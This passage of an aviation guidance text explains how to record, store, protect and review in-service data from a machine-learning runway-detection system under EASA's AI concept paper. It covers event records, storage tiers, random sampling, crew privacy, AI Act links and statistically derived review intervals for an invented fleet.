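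Only accident investigation needs a crash-protected recorder, because the investigator needs data from the one aircraft that crashed, and data from other flights can't replace it. Operators and design approval holders look for patterns across many flights, nearly all of which end normally. If a memory card fails, they lose data from only a few of the invented fleet's 73,000 approaches a year.

EASA allows one recorder to serve all these purposes. It says the AI-based system doesn't have to do the recording, and that sending the data to a dedicated recorder is often preferable. With a separate recorder, a fault that stops the runway model's computer is less likely to destroy the evidence of that fault. For the invented fleet, it would be practical to keep a large copy in ordinary memory for routine review and a small one in crash-protected memory for investigators.

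### What the objectives require

Under Objective SA-02, the applicant should identify the data needed for continuous safety assessment. In the suggested means of compliance, these data serve to detect problems or worsening trends that might reduce safety margins, and to confirm that design assumptions hold, especially those about the ODD. The applicant should also protect the integrity of the data.

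EXP-08 adds the results of the three monitoring checks, on inputs, outputs and confidence. The log should include passes as well as alarms, and distinguish a pass from a check that couldn't run. For instance, if the airport's weather report was missing, the entry should be "visibility not checked", not "visibility acceptable".

EXP-09 asks for the means to record and retrieve whatever people need to explain the system's behaviour after a flight, including its interactions with the user. It has five anticipated means of compliance:

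| Means of compliance | Subject | What EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-09-1 | Start and stop | Recording starts automatically, no later than the system starts operating, and stops no earlier than the system does |
| EXP-09-2 | Data for monitoring | The nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour; the inputs and outputs during it and, as far as possible, before it; enough information to follow trends |
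| EXP-09-3 | Access for monitoring | Timely and complete access, conversion tools and documentation, and the ability to collect data over long periods and process part of them automatically |
| EXP-09-4 | Data for investigation | The sequence of inputs and outputs, any breakdown in communication or cooperation with the user, and any unexpected behaviour relevant to the accident |
| EXP-09-5 | Recovery after an accident | Crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power, means to find it and read it if damaged, and conversion tools |

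The team should base its list of what to record on both EXP-09-2 and SA-02, because working only from EXP-09-2 could leave out some of the most useful records. For example, if the runway model marks the corners correctly despite unfamiliar white arrows, its behaviour hasn't deviated from what the designers expected. The frame still matters under SA-02 because it shows a condition that the training data lacked.

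Issue 02 also appears to contain a numbering error. SA-02 refers to a list of data under "MOC EXP-04-2", but EXP-04 has no such means of compliance. EXP-08 refers to the same kind of list under MOC EXP-09-2, which is almost certainly what EASA meant in SA-02 too. An applicant should note this in its compliance documents so that an assessor doesn't search for a requirement that doesn't exist.

### The event record

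An event record holds the data about one alarm, with enough context to reconstruct what the model received and produced. In the example below, an aircraft from the invented fleet is approaching the repaired runway, and the score passes the recording threshold of 2.33 but not the alert threshold of 3.09.

| Field | Invented example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 October 2026, 16:41:07.4 UTC, frame 412 of 600 | Puts events in order and links them to other recordings |
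| Aircraft and camera | Aircraft 17, camera C-0417 | Separates a fault on one aircraft from a problem at one runway |
| Versions | Model 2.1, monitor 1.4, ODD file 3, runway database of September | Lets engineers repeat the calculation with the same software and data |
| Score and thresholds | 2.71; record at 2.33, alert at 3.09 | Shows how unusual the frame was and why the aircraft did or didn't respond |
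| Other checks | Inside the ODD; corner shape passed; confidence 0.93 | Shows which checks noticed the problem and which missed it |
| Inputs | Frames 312 to 511; sun angle, visibility, position and height for each | Shows what the model received before and after the alarm |
| Outputs | Four corners per frame, and the deviation on the cockpit display | Lets a reviewer judge whether the model was wrong and what the crew saw |
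| Sensor health | Camera self-test passed, exposure normal, satellite fix valid | Separates an unfamiliar scene from a failing sensor |
| Flight phase | Final approach, 2.7 km from the aiming point, 141 metres above it | Shows how much time the crew had, and whether the system should have been in use |
| System response | Recorded only; guidance stayed on the display | Shows whether the response matched the design |
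| Crew action | Autopilot disconnected at 16:41:15, landed by eye | Shows how the event affected the flight |

The version field should identify the versions of the model, the monitor, the cropping software and the runway database, because a change to any of them can alter the result. If the record leaves out the monitor's version, a reviewer who sees alarms double in March can't tell whether the runways changed or a software update made the monitor more sensitive.

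The frames before the alarm often show how a problem began. Glare that spreads across the lens over ten seconds looks different from a camera fault that appears between two frames. The frames after the alarm show whether the model recovered. The record should also mark missing values as missing. If the software fills a gap with zero, a failed height sensor will make the aircraft appear to be on the ground.

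Crew action is the hardest field to interpret. The aircraft can record that a pilot disconnected the autopilot, but not whether the pilot distrusted the guidance or always flies the last part by hand. The operator can ask the crew, whose voluntary report may explain more than the rest of the record.

Before the system enters service, the team can test the records by giving one to an engineer who wasn't involved in the flight. The engineer loads the listed versions, runs the saved frames through them and compares the corners and scores with those from the aircraft. Small rounding differences are normal, but a large difference means the record is missing something.

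### How much to store

Suppose the camera produces 5 MB per frame. The invented fleet's 600-frame approaches then produce 3 GB each, which comes to 15 GB per aircraft per day and 219 TB a year for the fleet. Over a link of 10 megabits per second, one aircraft's daily data would take more than three hours to transfer. The team could save less in several ways:

| What the aircraft saves | Calculation | Size |
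|---|---|---|
| Whole approach, camera frames | 600 × 5 MB | 3 GB |
| 40 seconds on each side of an event, camera frames | 400 × 5 MB | 2 GB |
| 20 seconds on each side of an event, camera frames | 200 × 5 MB | 1 GB |
| Whole approach, images as the model receives them | 600 × 786,432 bytes | 0.47 GB |
| Whole approach, 512 numbers per frame | 600 × 512 × 4 bytes | 1.2 MB |

The 512 numbers could be the model's 384 features and 128 other values, such as the corners, the score, the check results, the aircraft's position and the camera settings. They take up about 2,400 times less space than the camera frames. Engineers can use them to test a new threshold on every past approach, or to look for a distribution shift, without transferring any pictures.

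Nobody can tell from 384 logged features that an image contained white arrows, and the features may not encode the arrows at all. Retraining also changes what the features mean, so engineers can't directly compare features from model 2.1 with those from model 2.2. They need the images to find out how the new model or its monitor would handle last year's approaches.

These sizes suggest a scheme with three tiers. The recording threshold of 2.33 produced 55 genuine events and 729 needless records a year in the earlier example, so the aircraft would save about 784 event windows:

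| Tier | When the aircraft keeps it | Approaches per year | Size of each | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Every approach | 73,000 | 1.2 MB | 0.09 TB |
| Event window, 20 seconds on each side | Score above the recording threshold | 784 | 1 GB | 0.78 TB |
| Complete approach | 1 in 100, chosen at random | 730 | 3 GB | 2.2 TB |

The total is about 3.1 TB a year, or 1.4% of the full amount. The random sample takes up most of it, so a team short of space could save those images as the model receives them, which would cut this tier to about 0.34 TB. But the team would lose the original camera frames, which engineers can use to find cropping errors and may want if a later model uses larger images.

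Alarms are unpredictable, so the aircraft has to hold recent frames in a temporary buffer. The simplest buffer holds the whole approach. After landing, the software copies the event window to permanent memory and clears the rest. Other events should also trigger a save, including a go-around, a failed output check and a large disagreement with satellite positioning. Otherwise the software might discard the frames from an approach on which the crew rejected the guidance but the out-of-distribution score stayed low.

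The system has to write the copy for investigators to crash-protected memory during the approach, not after landing. For the latest approach, the images as the model received them and the 512 numbers per frame take up about 0.47 GB, and the next approach can overwrite them.

Ordinary photo compression makes files much smaller by changing pixel values slightly, which may alter the corners or the score. The event window should use lossless compression, which restores every pixel exactly, unless tests show that a lossy method leaves the results almost unchanged.

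### Why flagged approaches are not enough

Suppose the guidance is wrong on 40 of the 784 flagged approaches and on 150 of the 72,216 unflagged ones. A reviewer who sees only flagged records will find 40 errors and may conclude that the monitor catches nearly all errors, although it has missed almost four out of five.

Software on the ground can find some of the missed errors, such as the parallel taxiway, by searching the numbers from all 73,000 approaches for disagreements with the satellite fix. But this comparison also relies on the runway database. If the database and the model both place the threshold at its old position, and the score is also low, no automatic check would flag the approach. A person who looks at the picture can see that the painted line has moved.

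The fleet must therefore keep a random sample of unflagged approaches, with their images. A 1-in-100 sample would contain, on average, 1.5 of the 150 errors missed each year. That is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but a single example is enough to show that the monitor can miss this kind of error. The sample also gives reviewers ordinary in-service approaches to compare with the unusual ones.

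EASA's objectives in Issue 02 require the data to support analysis of trends over longer periods, statistical studies and a check that the ODD assumptions hold. Flagged records alone can't support these, because they overrepresent unusual conditions by design. This is the case for also recording a random sample, which Issue 02 doesn't prescribe.

Software should choose the sample before each approach begins, without regard to the score. If reviewers chose "typical" approaches afterwards, they would tend to pick those that looked normal. Choosing in advance also works if the monitor fails and stops raising alarms. About 8 of the 730 chosen approaches would have a flagged event, and the other 722 or so would form the unflagged sample.

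A 1-in-100 sample covers small airports poorly. A runway with 50 approaches a year has only about a 40% chance of appearing in that year's sample. The aircraft could sample rarely used runways more often, for example 1 approach in 10. Each record must then include its chance of selection, or the small airports will distort any average calculated from the sample.

### Starting, stopping and keeping time

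MOC EXP-09-1 rules out a recorder that starts only when an alarm sounds. In the tiered scheme, the stream of 512 numbers per frame would run from when the camera and model start until after they have shut down. The alarm would determine only which images the aircraft keeps. The designer also has to define "operating" carefully, because the model may run for half a minute before any guidance appears on the display, and a fault during that time could explain what the crew saw later.

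Each recording should end with a closing marker. If the marker is missing, the reviewer knows that the recorder lost power or crashed and that the data are incomplete. The operator can also compare the number of recordings with the flight schedule, to tell a broken recorder from a month without events. If aircraft 17 made 150 approaches last month and produced 138 files, someone needs to look for the other 12.

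Accurate timing matters because reviewers combine data from several sources. The aircraft flies at about 64 metres per second on approach, so if the clocks of the camera and the satellite receiver differ by five seconds, the model's position will appear to be wrong by 320 metres along the approach path and almost 17 metres in height. The moved threshold causes errors of almost the same size (300 and 16 metres), so a reviewer searching for that event could mistake a clock fault for it.

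To avoid this, the system should timestamp every frame with the time the camera took it, not the time the software saved it, and should use one clock for all the data. If it has to use two clocks, it should record both readings at the start and end of each approach so that engineers can correct for the difference.

### Integrity, retrieval and retention

Recorded data can be accidentally damaged, lost or deliberately changed, and each problem needs its own check. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, reveals accidental damage, and sequence numbers reveal missing files. A digital signature reveals deliberate changes, provided the attacker doesn't have the signing key.

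Deliberate changes to data are a particular concern for machine learning. EASA asks applicants to consider "poisoning", in which an attacker alters data to change how a model behaves. If engineers retrain the runway model on images from service, anyone who can alter those images can influence the next version. Event records also need protection from unauthorised readers, because they pair the model's inputs with its outputs, and an attacker could study these pairs to find weaknesses in the model.

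Retrieval can fail even when the data are intact. MOC EXP-09-3 calls for timely and complete access, and for the tools and documentation needed to turn the data into a form people can analyse. An airline that has to send every file to the supplier and wait a month for a report doesn't have timely access. The airline should be able to open a record itself, view the frames with the corners drawn on them and export the numbers. The contract should also cover what happens to the tools if the supplier closes down or stops supporting that version.

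The means of compliance for EXP-09 give no number of days for which anyone must keep the data. In its 2025 amendments on FDM, EASA includes conditions on the retention of raw flight data and event analyses, along with performance objectives for collecting and processing the data. The amendments apply from two years after their publication. For the images and model data, the designer can derive a period from their use. The invented fleet might choose these:

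- It keeps the numbers from every approach for as long as the model is in service, because they take up only 0.09 TB a year and show slow changes.
- It keeps event windows until reviewers have closed the event and any resulting update has been in service for a year. If a window served as evidence for an approval, the design approval holder keeps it as long as the rest of that evidence.
- It keeps the random sample for at least two years, so that reviewers can compare one winter with another.

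The amount of data saved in the aircraft's memory also needs a limit. One aircraft would save about 6 GB in an ordinary month, but it could fill a 64 GB memory in about 12 days if it were based at the repaired airport and every approach raised an alarm, because it would then save 5 GB of event windows a day. A simple rule that overwrites the oldest files would delete the random sample and the records of other problems to make room for more pictures of the same arrows.

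A better rule would limit repeats. For example, after saving ten event windows from the same runway in a week, the aircraft could save only the numbers and one image from each further approach, unless the score is much higher than before. Reviewers would still have ten complete examples and know how often the event occurred. Downloading the data early would also help, because a cluster of alarms is a reason to look at the data soon.

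### Protecting the crew's identity

A record without names can still identify a pilot, because the date, aircraft and runway are enough to find the flight, and the airline's roster shows who flew it. Pilots who expect punishment may avoid the system or stop writing reports, and reviewers would then lose the best explanation of many events.

Operators already have procedures for this in their FDM programmes. In the 2025 amendments, EASA strengthens internal checks on these procedures and recommends the same protection for other uses of FDM data. It acknowledges that some changes may require new agreements with flight crew representatives. An airline renegotiating its FDM agreement could include the records from machine-learning systems.

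The data can be divided by who needs them. The design approval holder needs the images, outputs, versions and sensor data, and often the crew's action, but seldom the flight number or exact date. The operator could replace the flight number and date with an event number, and keep the key linking event numbers to flights in its safety office. Sun angle and weather would stay in the record because engineers need them to interpret the images. Someone could still identify the flight by combining the remaining details with public flight-tracking data, so access limits and a contractual ban on identifying crews are still necessary.

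Recordings for investigators can be more intrusive. MOC EXP-09-4 mentions voice communications and images of the user's workstation as possible additions, if needed to show that cooperation with the system broke down. The runway system only advises the crew, so the operator has little reason to use such data in routine monitoring. Voice and image recordings belong only in the crash-protected copy, under the rules for accident investigation.

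The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants further limits. It told Halldale that pilots' operational data should be used only with specific collective consent and within the scope of the originally certified system, and never for punishment or commercial exploitation. The scope condition could cause a dispute over retraining, because a new model version is arguably outside that scope, and a different product built from the same images certainly is. The agreement should therefore cover retraining explicitly. As a compromise, it might allow engineers to retrain on runway images, which reveal little about the pilot, but limit the crew-action field to safety reviews.

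### Logging under the AI Act and newer drafts

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI-based safety components of products among the high-risk uses.

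These purposes largely match those in Issue 02. The provider's monitoring corresponds to the design approval holder's continuous safety assessment, and the user's monitoring to the operator's safety management. Article 12 doesn't mention crash-protected memory, which comes from aviation's own rules.

Article 108 amends the aviation Basic Regulation. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, in certain areas such as airworthiness, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Those requirements include logging capability (Article 12), but Article 108 doesn't apply Article 12 directly to aircraft.

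Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, both in Section 3, set a minimum retention period of six months. Article 108 doesn't refer to that section, so six months may not be the legal period for an airline's runway images. It may still be a useful comparison, though reviewers couldn't compare two winters with only six months of data.

The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, moved the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment software, to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I products is 2 August 2028. Neither date by itself starts a logging duty for the runway system. That duty will begin when an aviation rule includes it.

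Such a rule could build on EASA's NPA 2025-07. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that, under this proposal, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The records are to support oversight, investigations and continuous safety improvement. Issue 02 already lists investigation and safety improvement as uses, but not oversight by the authority. A team that follows Issue 02 should therefore also plan how an inspector will get access to individual records.

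EASA's proposed Issue 03 covers remote users, for whom the aircraft's log may not be enough. If a remote pilot sees guidance two seconds late, that log may still show a correct output at the correct time. Only a second log at the control station, aligned with the one on the aircraft, would reveal the delay. The invented fleet doesn't need a second log because its crew is on board.

*prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard, could serve as a checklist for general logging practice. It has clauses on storage and retention, on log protection and privacy, and on which events to log, including those that may indicate a substantial modification. But it isn't specific to aircraft, so it can't replace the means of compliance for EXP-09.

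EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, has drafted one for recording systems in advanced air mobility, a category that includes drones. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE invites comments on draft AAM aircraft recording systems standard*, the draft covers recording on the aircraft and at the control station, as well as recording of the command-and-control link. It applies to the whole system rather than a single piece of equipment, and the extent of the recording requirements depends on the type of operation. Comments were due by 15 February 2026, so a final version may have replaced the draft, which EUROCAE can confirm.

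## How often to review the records, and who does it

EASA expects an applicant to set a review period but doesn't specify its length. In Objective SA-03 of its concept paper (Issue 02), it asks the applicant to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions hold in service. The applicant does this in preparation for service, so the interval is a design decision that an assessor can question. For the runway system, one assumption is that 1 approach in 1,000 has an out-of-distribution event. The applicant has to state how it will measure that rate, what increase should cause concern and how often someone will check.

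EASA also wants the data behind the metrics to include incidents and near misses, and to let people find the root cause of a problem and start corrective action. A monthly count of alarms with no link to the individual records wouldn't meet this expectation.

For airworthiness, EASA suggests implementing SA-03 through a candidate certification maintenance requirement (CCMR), a periodic check that the safety analysis relies on to find a hidden failure in time. Other domains, including air operations, still need specific guidance. Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 are drafts, so a team should check the final texts for a fixed interval before setting its schedule. It should also check the standard that a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group is developing, because EASA plans to complete its means of compliance as industry standards progress.

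### The timetable for flight data monitoring

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the closest existing practice to reviewing these logs. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) introduces explicit time limits for FDM from 1 January 2028 and keeps the older conditions in force until the end of 2027. The limits are non-binding "acceptable means of compliance", so an operator may propose another way to comply with the underlying rule.

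| Task | Condition from 2028 | Effect in the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Process the data from a flight | For 80% of collected flights, within 22 days or before the aircraft's next 10 flights | 22 days, or about 2 days |
| Notice that an aircraft has stopped supplying data | Within 22 days or 10 flights | 22 days, or about 2 days |
| Restore the supply of data | Within 120 days of learning of the failure | Up to 600 approaches without records |
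| Validate a significant event | For 80% of such events, within 15 days of detection by the software | Up to 37 days after the flight |
| Keep the flight data | At least until someone has analysed the valid significant events | No fixed number of days |

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025) sets the 15-day limit for offshore helicopters. The limit for aeroplanes is probably the same, because EASA copied every aeroplane condition that didn't depend on the type of aircraft into the helicopter text. To validate an event, the operator decides whether it reflects a real deviation that is abnormal for that flight, and the authority may ask the operator to explain how it decides. For the runway system, the operator would need similar written criteria for confirming that a frame was unlike the training data.

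These limits are too loose to be targets for the invented fleet. Many FDM events concern how a crew flew one approach, such as a descent that was too steep, and the immediate danger ends when the aircraft lands, but a moved runway threshold remains a danger to the next aircraft. If processing takes 22 days and validation another 15, the fleet makes 7,400 approaches before anyone confirms the event.

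The conditions also allow one aircraft to go unmonitored for a long time. EASA's consultation on the amendments, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-02* (2024), set a separate target for collecting flights from each aeroplane. After comments from the industry, EASA replaced this with a target for the operator's flights as a whole. In the helicopter text, an operator with 20 or more aircraft needs valid data from 80% of its flights. The invented fleet could lose all the data from aircraft 17, which makes only 2.5% of the approaches, and still meet the target. Only the separate 120-day limit would then press the operator to repair the recorder. If aircraft 17 also had a dirty lens, nobody on the ground would see the evidence.

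### Reporting deadlines

Regulation (EU) 376/2014 sets binding deadlines for reporting safety occurrences. Pilots, engineers and others with a duty to report have 72 hours after becoming aware of an occurrence. Their organisation then has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to inform the authority. If the organisation's analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original notification and, in principle, final results within three months. Part 21, which contains the EU's rules for design organisations, gives a design approval holder 72 hours to report after it identifies a possible unsafe condition.

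An out-of-distribution alarm probably doesn't require a report by itself, since the model may have handled the frame correctly. Wrong guidance that a crew followed on final approach is much more likely to require one. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018 lists the occurrences that people must report, and the operator should decide in advance which kinds of event record could describe one of them. EASA's *NPA 2025-102* (2025) proposes new guidance on occurrence reporting for Part 21 and the maintenance rules, so the detailed procedures may change.

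The 72-hour deadlines start only when somebody becomes aware of a problem, so they don't determine how often the records must be reviewed. Suppose an aircraft records wrong guidance on 1 March and an analyst opens the file on 1 April. A report on 3 April would be on time, even though the fleet would have flown with the problem for a month. Part 21 also requires the design approval holder to collect, investigate and analyse data, but it sets no fixed interval for this either, so the applicant has to derive one from the risk.

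### From a hidden failure to a review interval

The CCMR approach offers a way to do this. Some failures have no visible effect until something else fails. A standby pump, for example, can break months before the main pump does, and nobody notices until the aircraft needs it. If the safety analysis assumes that someone will find the broken pump within a certain time, the designer proposes a periodic check. The check is only a "candidate" because a committee still has to consider whether to make it mandatory or whether ordinary maintenance already covers it.

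Suppose the standby pump fails at a rate *s*, the main pump fails at a rate *m*, and mechanics test the standby pump every *T* flight hours. A failure can happen at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for *T*/2 on average. The rate at which the aircraft loses both pumps is then approximately

*m* × *s* × *T*/2.

With made-up rates of 1 failure in 10,000 hours for the main pump and 1 in 100,000 for the standby pump, the result is *T* × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the safety target is 1 in 10 million hours, *T* can be no more than 200 hours.

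A distribution shift is hidden in a similar way, because most flights still end normally after the assumption behind the approval has stopped being true. But the pump formula doesn't apply directly, for three reasons. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from tests and service records, but nobody has a comparable rate for airports repainting their runways or airlines changing their routes. A shift can also affect every aircraft in the fleet at once. And a reviewer who counts events may see an ordinary number even after the true rate has doubled, whereas a mechanic who tests a broken pump will almost certainly find the fault.

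A team can avoid the need for a failure rate by assuming that the shift has already happened and asking how long the fleet could tolerate it:

longest acceptable exposure = extra events allowed / extra events per day.

Suppose the invented fleet can average 1.25 events per 1,000 approaches over a year, instead of 1, and still meet the targets in its safety assessment. That allows about 18 events beyond the expected 73. If the rate doubled, the fleet would have 0.2 extra events a day and use up this allowance in 91 days. If the rate tripled, the allowance would last 46 days.

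The 91 days must cover the time from the first affected flight until the risk ends. If reviewers may take 15 days to validate an event, and the operator needs another 10 days to stop crews from using the guidance where it is unreliable, 66 days remain for noticing the shift. An assessor should look for this reasoning in the applicant's answer to SA-03. An applicant who proposes quarterly reviews because the safety board meets quarterly has not linked the interval to the risk.

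### How soon a count reveals a doubled rate

The invented fleet expects 6 confirmed events in 30 days. If events are independent, the chance of exactly *k* events when *μ* are expected is given by the Poisson formula:

*μ*ᵏ × e⁻ᵘ / *k*!, where *u* = *μ*.

Adding up these chances for 12 events, 13 events and so on gives a probability of 2.0% for 12 or more. An alarm at 12 would therefore be false in about one ordinary month in 50. For a 90-day period, with 18 events expected, an alarm at 28 has a similar false alarm rate of 1.7%. The chance that one complete review period triggers the alarm depends on how much the rate has changed:

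| True event rate | Expected in 30 days | Chance of 12 or more | Expected in 90 days | Chance of 28 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 6 | 2.0% | 18 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 times as high | 9 | 20% | 27 | 45% |
| Doubled | 12 | 54% | 36 | 93% |
| Tripled | 18 | 95% | 54 | Nearly 100% |

The longer period detects a doubled rate much more reliably, because chance variation matters less when the counts are larger. But reliability per review isn't the same as speed. A shift usually begins partway through a period, so the first review afterwards covers a mixture of old and new conditions. With monthly reviews, the average wait for that review is 15 days, and it detects a doubled rate only 23% of the time. In the other 77% of cases, the team waits for later reviews, each with a 54% chance of success. This takes another 30/0.54, or 56 days, on average. The average delay is therefore

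15 + 0.77 × 56 = 58 days.

The same calculation gives 98 days for quarterly reviews, which is too slow on average because only 66 days are available. Monthly reviews are fast enough on average. A quicker calculation assumes that the doubled rate applied for the whole period before the first review. It gives 41 days for monthly reviews and 52 for quarterly ones, so quarterly reviews also appear to meet the limit. A team that presents such figures should show how it treated the first period, when the doubled rate applied for only part of the time.

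Some delays would also be much longer than the 58-day average. After three monthly reviews, a doubled rate would still be undetected about one time in six. If the safety case requires 95% confidence of detecting the shift within 66 days, this monthly count doesn't provide it.

The calculation is optimistic in other ways:

- The events may cluster. If every cause produces exactly three events, the expected 6 events come from only two causes, and four causes are enough to trigger the alarm. The false alarm rate then rises from 2% to 14%. Counting distinct causes, such as "new markings at one airport", reduces this problem.
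- The monitor misses some events. With a recording threshold of 2.33, it would save about 75% of them, or 4.5 in 30 days. An alarm at 10 would then have a false alarm rate of 1.7%, but would detect a doubled rate only 41% of the time.
- The assumed rate may be wrong from the start. If the team estimates it from 18 events in the first 90 days of service, the estimate has a standard error of about 24%.
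- The number of flights varies. An airline that flies more in summer will have more events even if the risk per approach stays the same, so the expected count has to follow the number of approaches.

Counting unreviewed records instead of confirmed events would save work, but it would be unlikely to reveal a doubling in genuine events. The aircraft would store about 64 records in 30 days, nearly all of them false alarms. If genuine events doubled, the count would rise by only 4 or 5, well within the usual random variation of about 8. A count of all records can still reveal a broad change, such as a new camera setting, that raises the scores of ordinary approaches, but someone has to look at the pictures to find out whether strange runways have become more common.

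### A running total between reviews

A monthly count discards useful information because it starts again at zero. Eleven events in March and eleven in April cause no alarm, although 22 events in two months would be surprising when the fleet expects 12. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. For the invented fleet, reviewers could update a total every week:

new total = previous total + confirmed events this week − 2, but never less than 0.

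The expected rate for the fleet is 1.4 events a week, and a doubled rate would be 2.8. The number subtracted from the total each week should lie between the two. The best value for detecting a doubling is 1.4/ln 2, or 2.02, which rounds to 2. In ordinary weeks, the total tends to fall back to zero. After the rate doubles, the total rises by about 0.8 a week on average.

Suppose the alarm level is 6, and there are 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 and 5 events in seven successive weeks. The total starts at 0 and is 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 7 at the end of each week, so the alarm comes in the seventh week, although no single week's count would have triggered it alone.

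With the same assumptions as before, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Count every 30 days, alarm at 12 | 4 years | 58 days |
| Count every 90 days, alarm at 28 | 14 years | 98 days |
| Weekly running total, alarm at 6 | 6 years | 49 days |
| Weekly running total, alarm at 7 | 12 years | 58 days |

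With the alarm set at 6, the running total is nine days faster than the monthly count and has fewer false alarms. With the alarm set at 7, it is as fast as the monthly count and has a third as many false alarms. The improvement is modest because events are rare. Even a perfect calculation needs several weeks of data to distinguish 1.4 events a week from 2.8.

The test depends on reviewers confirming events promptly. If they confirm an event late, they should add it to the week of the flight and recalculate every later total. Otherwise, clearing a backlog in one afternoon could look like a sudden rise in events. The test is designed to detect a lasting increase in the fleet's rate, so reviewers should act on a single frightening event without waiting for the total to reach 6.

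### A layered schedule

One wrong landing position needs attention within days, while a slow change in the lighting of a fleet's approaches may take months to confirm, so the schedule below sets reviews at different intervals. These intervals are proposals for the invented fleet, and the last column shows how they relate to existing rules and guidance.

| Review | Timing | Main reviewers | Basis |
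|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | After every flight, or overnight at the latest | Ground software, with an FDM analyst responsible for it | Reasoning. The FDM guidance allows 22 days or 10 flights |
| Serious events | Within 3 days | FDM analyst, pilot and machine-learning engineer | Reasoning. The FDM guidance allows 15 days for 80% of significant events, while the 72-hour reporting deadlines are law |
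| Other flagged records and the random sample | Every week | Machine-learning engineer and FDM analyst | Reasoning from the running total |
| Trends | Every month | Operator's safety manager and the design approval holder's safety engineer | Reasoning from the 66-day limit |
| Safety assessment | Every year | Design approval holder | EASA suggests the update, but the interval is reasoning |
| Change in operation or equipment | Before the change where possible, and soon after it | The organisation making the change, with the design approval holder | Reasoning |

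The software that runs after each flight should first check that the recording is complete. It can then sort the events by score, look for disagreements between the model and the satellite position, and compare the approach with others at the same runway. For the invented fleet, an event would count as serious if the score passed the alert threshold, an output check failed, or the crew abandoned the guidance or went around. A large disagreement between the model and the satellite position would also count, even with a low score.

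The workload would be manageable, at about five hours a week. The alert threshold of 3.09 would produce about 107 alerts a year, or two a week, of which 34 a year would be genuine and 73 false. Go-arounds and failed checks would add some more. In all, the recording threshold would supply about 15 records a week and the random sample another 14, and each of these 29 records is assumed to take ten minutes to review. If the reviewers fell behind, the team should find more people or a better monitor rather than raise the recording threshold, which would shorten the queue but leave some events unrecorded.

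The weekly and monthly reviews need the metrics that SA-03 asks for. The invented fleet could define them like this:

| Metric | Target or expected value | Threshold for investigation | Evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed events in the fleet | 1.4 | Running total of 6 | One week |
| Confirmed events on one aircraft | 0.15 | 3 | 30 days |
| Model errors found in the random sample of unflagged approaches | 1.5 | 5 | One year |
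| Approaches with a complete recording | 100% | Below 95% | One week |
| Approaches with the sun below 15 degrees | 15% | 18% | 12 months, updated monthly |

The limit for individual aircraft helps to find problems that the fleet's total could hide, such as a scratched lens. The chance that one aircraft has three independent events in 30 days is only about 0.05%, so the chance that at least one of 40 aircraft does is about 2% per month. A similar limit for each runway would help to find a moved threshold, but each runway would need its own expected count, because a busy airport produces more events than a quiet one.

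The random-sample limit also has a false alarm rate of about 2%. The team should set the sun limit by recalculating the model's overall error rate with a larger share of low-sun approaches and finding the point at which the safety margin becomes too small. A statistical test would be too sensitive for this, because with 73,000 approaches a year it would detect even a change in that share from 15% to 15.5%, which might not matter in practice. Using a full year of data prevents an ordinary winter from causing an alarm.

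The design approval holder should repeat the original safety calculation once a year, using the rates observed in service. EASA anticipates this update as a way to measure how much safety margins have eroded, but doesn't say how often to do it. The calculation can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single metric. For example, if false alerts, missed events and low-sun approaches all rise slightly, each might stay below its threshold while the combined risk exceeds the target.

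### Reviews triggered by a change

An upcoming change is a reason to review the records ahead of schedule, and people often know about one in advance. For example, airports publish notices of runway works, airlines plan new routes months ahead, and engineers know when they will replace a camera.

For a new airport, the team can compare the runway with the training images before the first flight, then examine the records from the first 20 approaches, whether or not the monitor flagged them. If 1 approach in 10 has an out-of-distribution event, there is an 88% chance that the 20 records will include at least one. If the rate is only 1 in 100, that chance falls to 18%, so an early review can find a runway that matches the training images poorly, but can't show that the runway is as safe as the others. A temporary change at a familiar airport, such as a moved threshold, deserves the same checks.

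A season can bring combinations of conditions that nobody has seen in service, such as low sun on a wet runway. The first winter is the most informative because the team has no earlier winter to compare it with. Reviewers should check the records from the first weeks of low-sun approaches in autumn instead of waiting for the annual calculation. In later years, they can compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

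Reviewers should check the effect of a new camera or lens by comparing aircraft that have it with aircraft that don't. If mechanics first install it on five of the airline's 40 aircraft, reviewers can compare records from those five with records from the other 35 at the same runways in the same weeks. Weather and repainted markings affect both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the new equipment. Reviewers can't make this comparison if the airline changes all 40 cameras in one weekend.

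A new version of the model or monitor changes what the score means, so engineers should run the old and new versions on the same recorded approaches and compare the results before using the new one. EASA's FDM guidance similarly advises operators that change their analysis software to keep the old software running for several months to check the new results. For the runway system, the team should also calculate a new expected event rate and restart the running total. Otherwise, the extra events flagged by a more sensitive monitor will look like an increase in danger.

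### Who is responsible

The operator and the design approval holder have to review the events together, because each holds information the other lacks. The operator's FDM analyst traces the flight, and a pilot judges whether the crew responded reasonably and how much time they had. The design approval holder's machine-learning engineer compares the frame with the training images and reruns the model.

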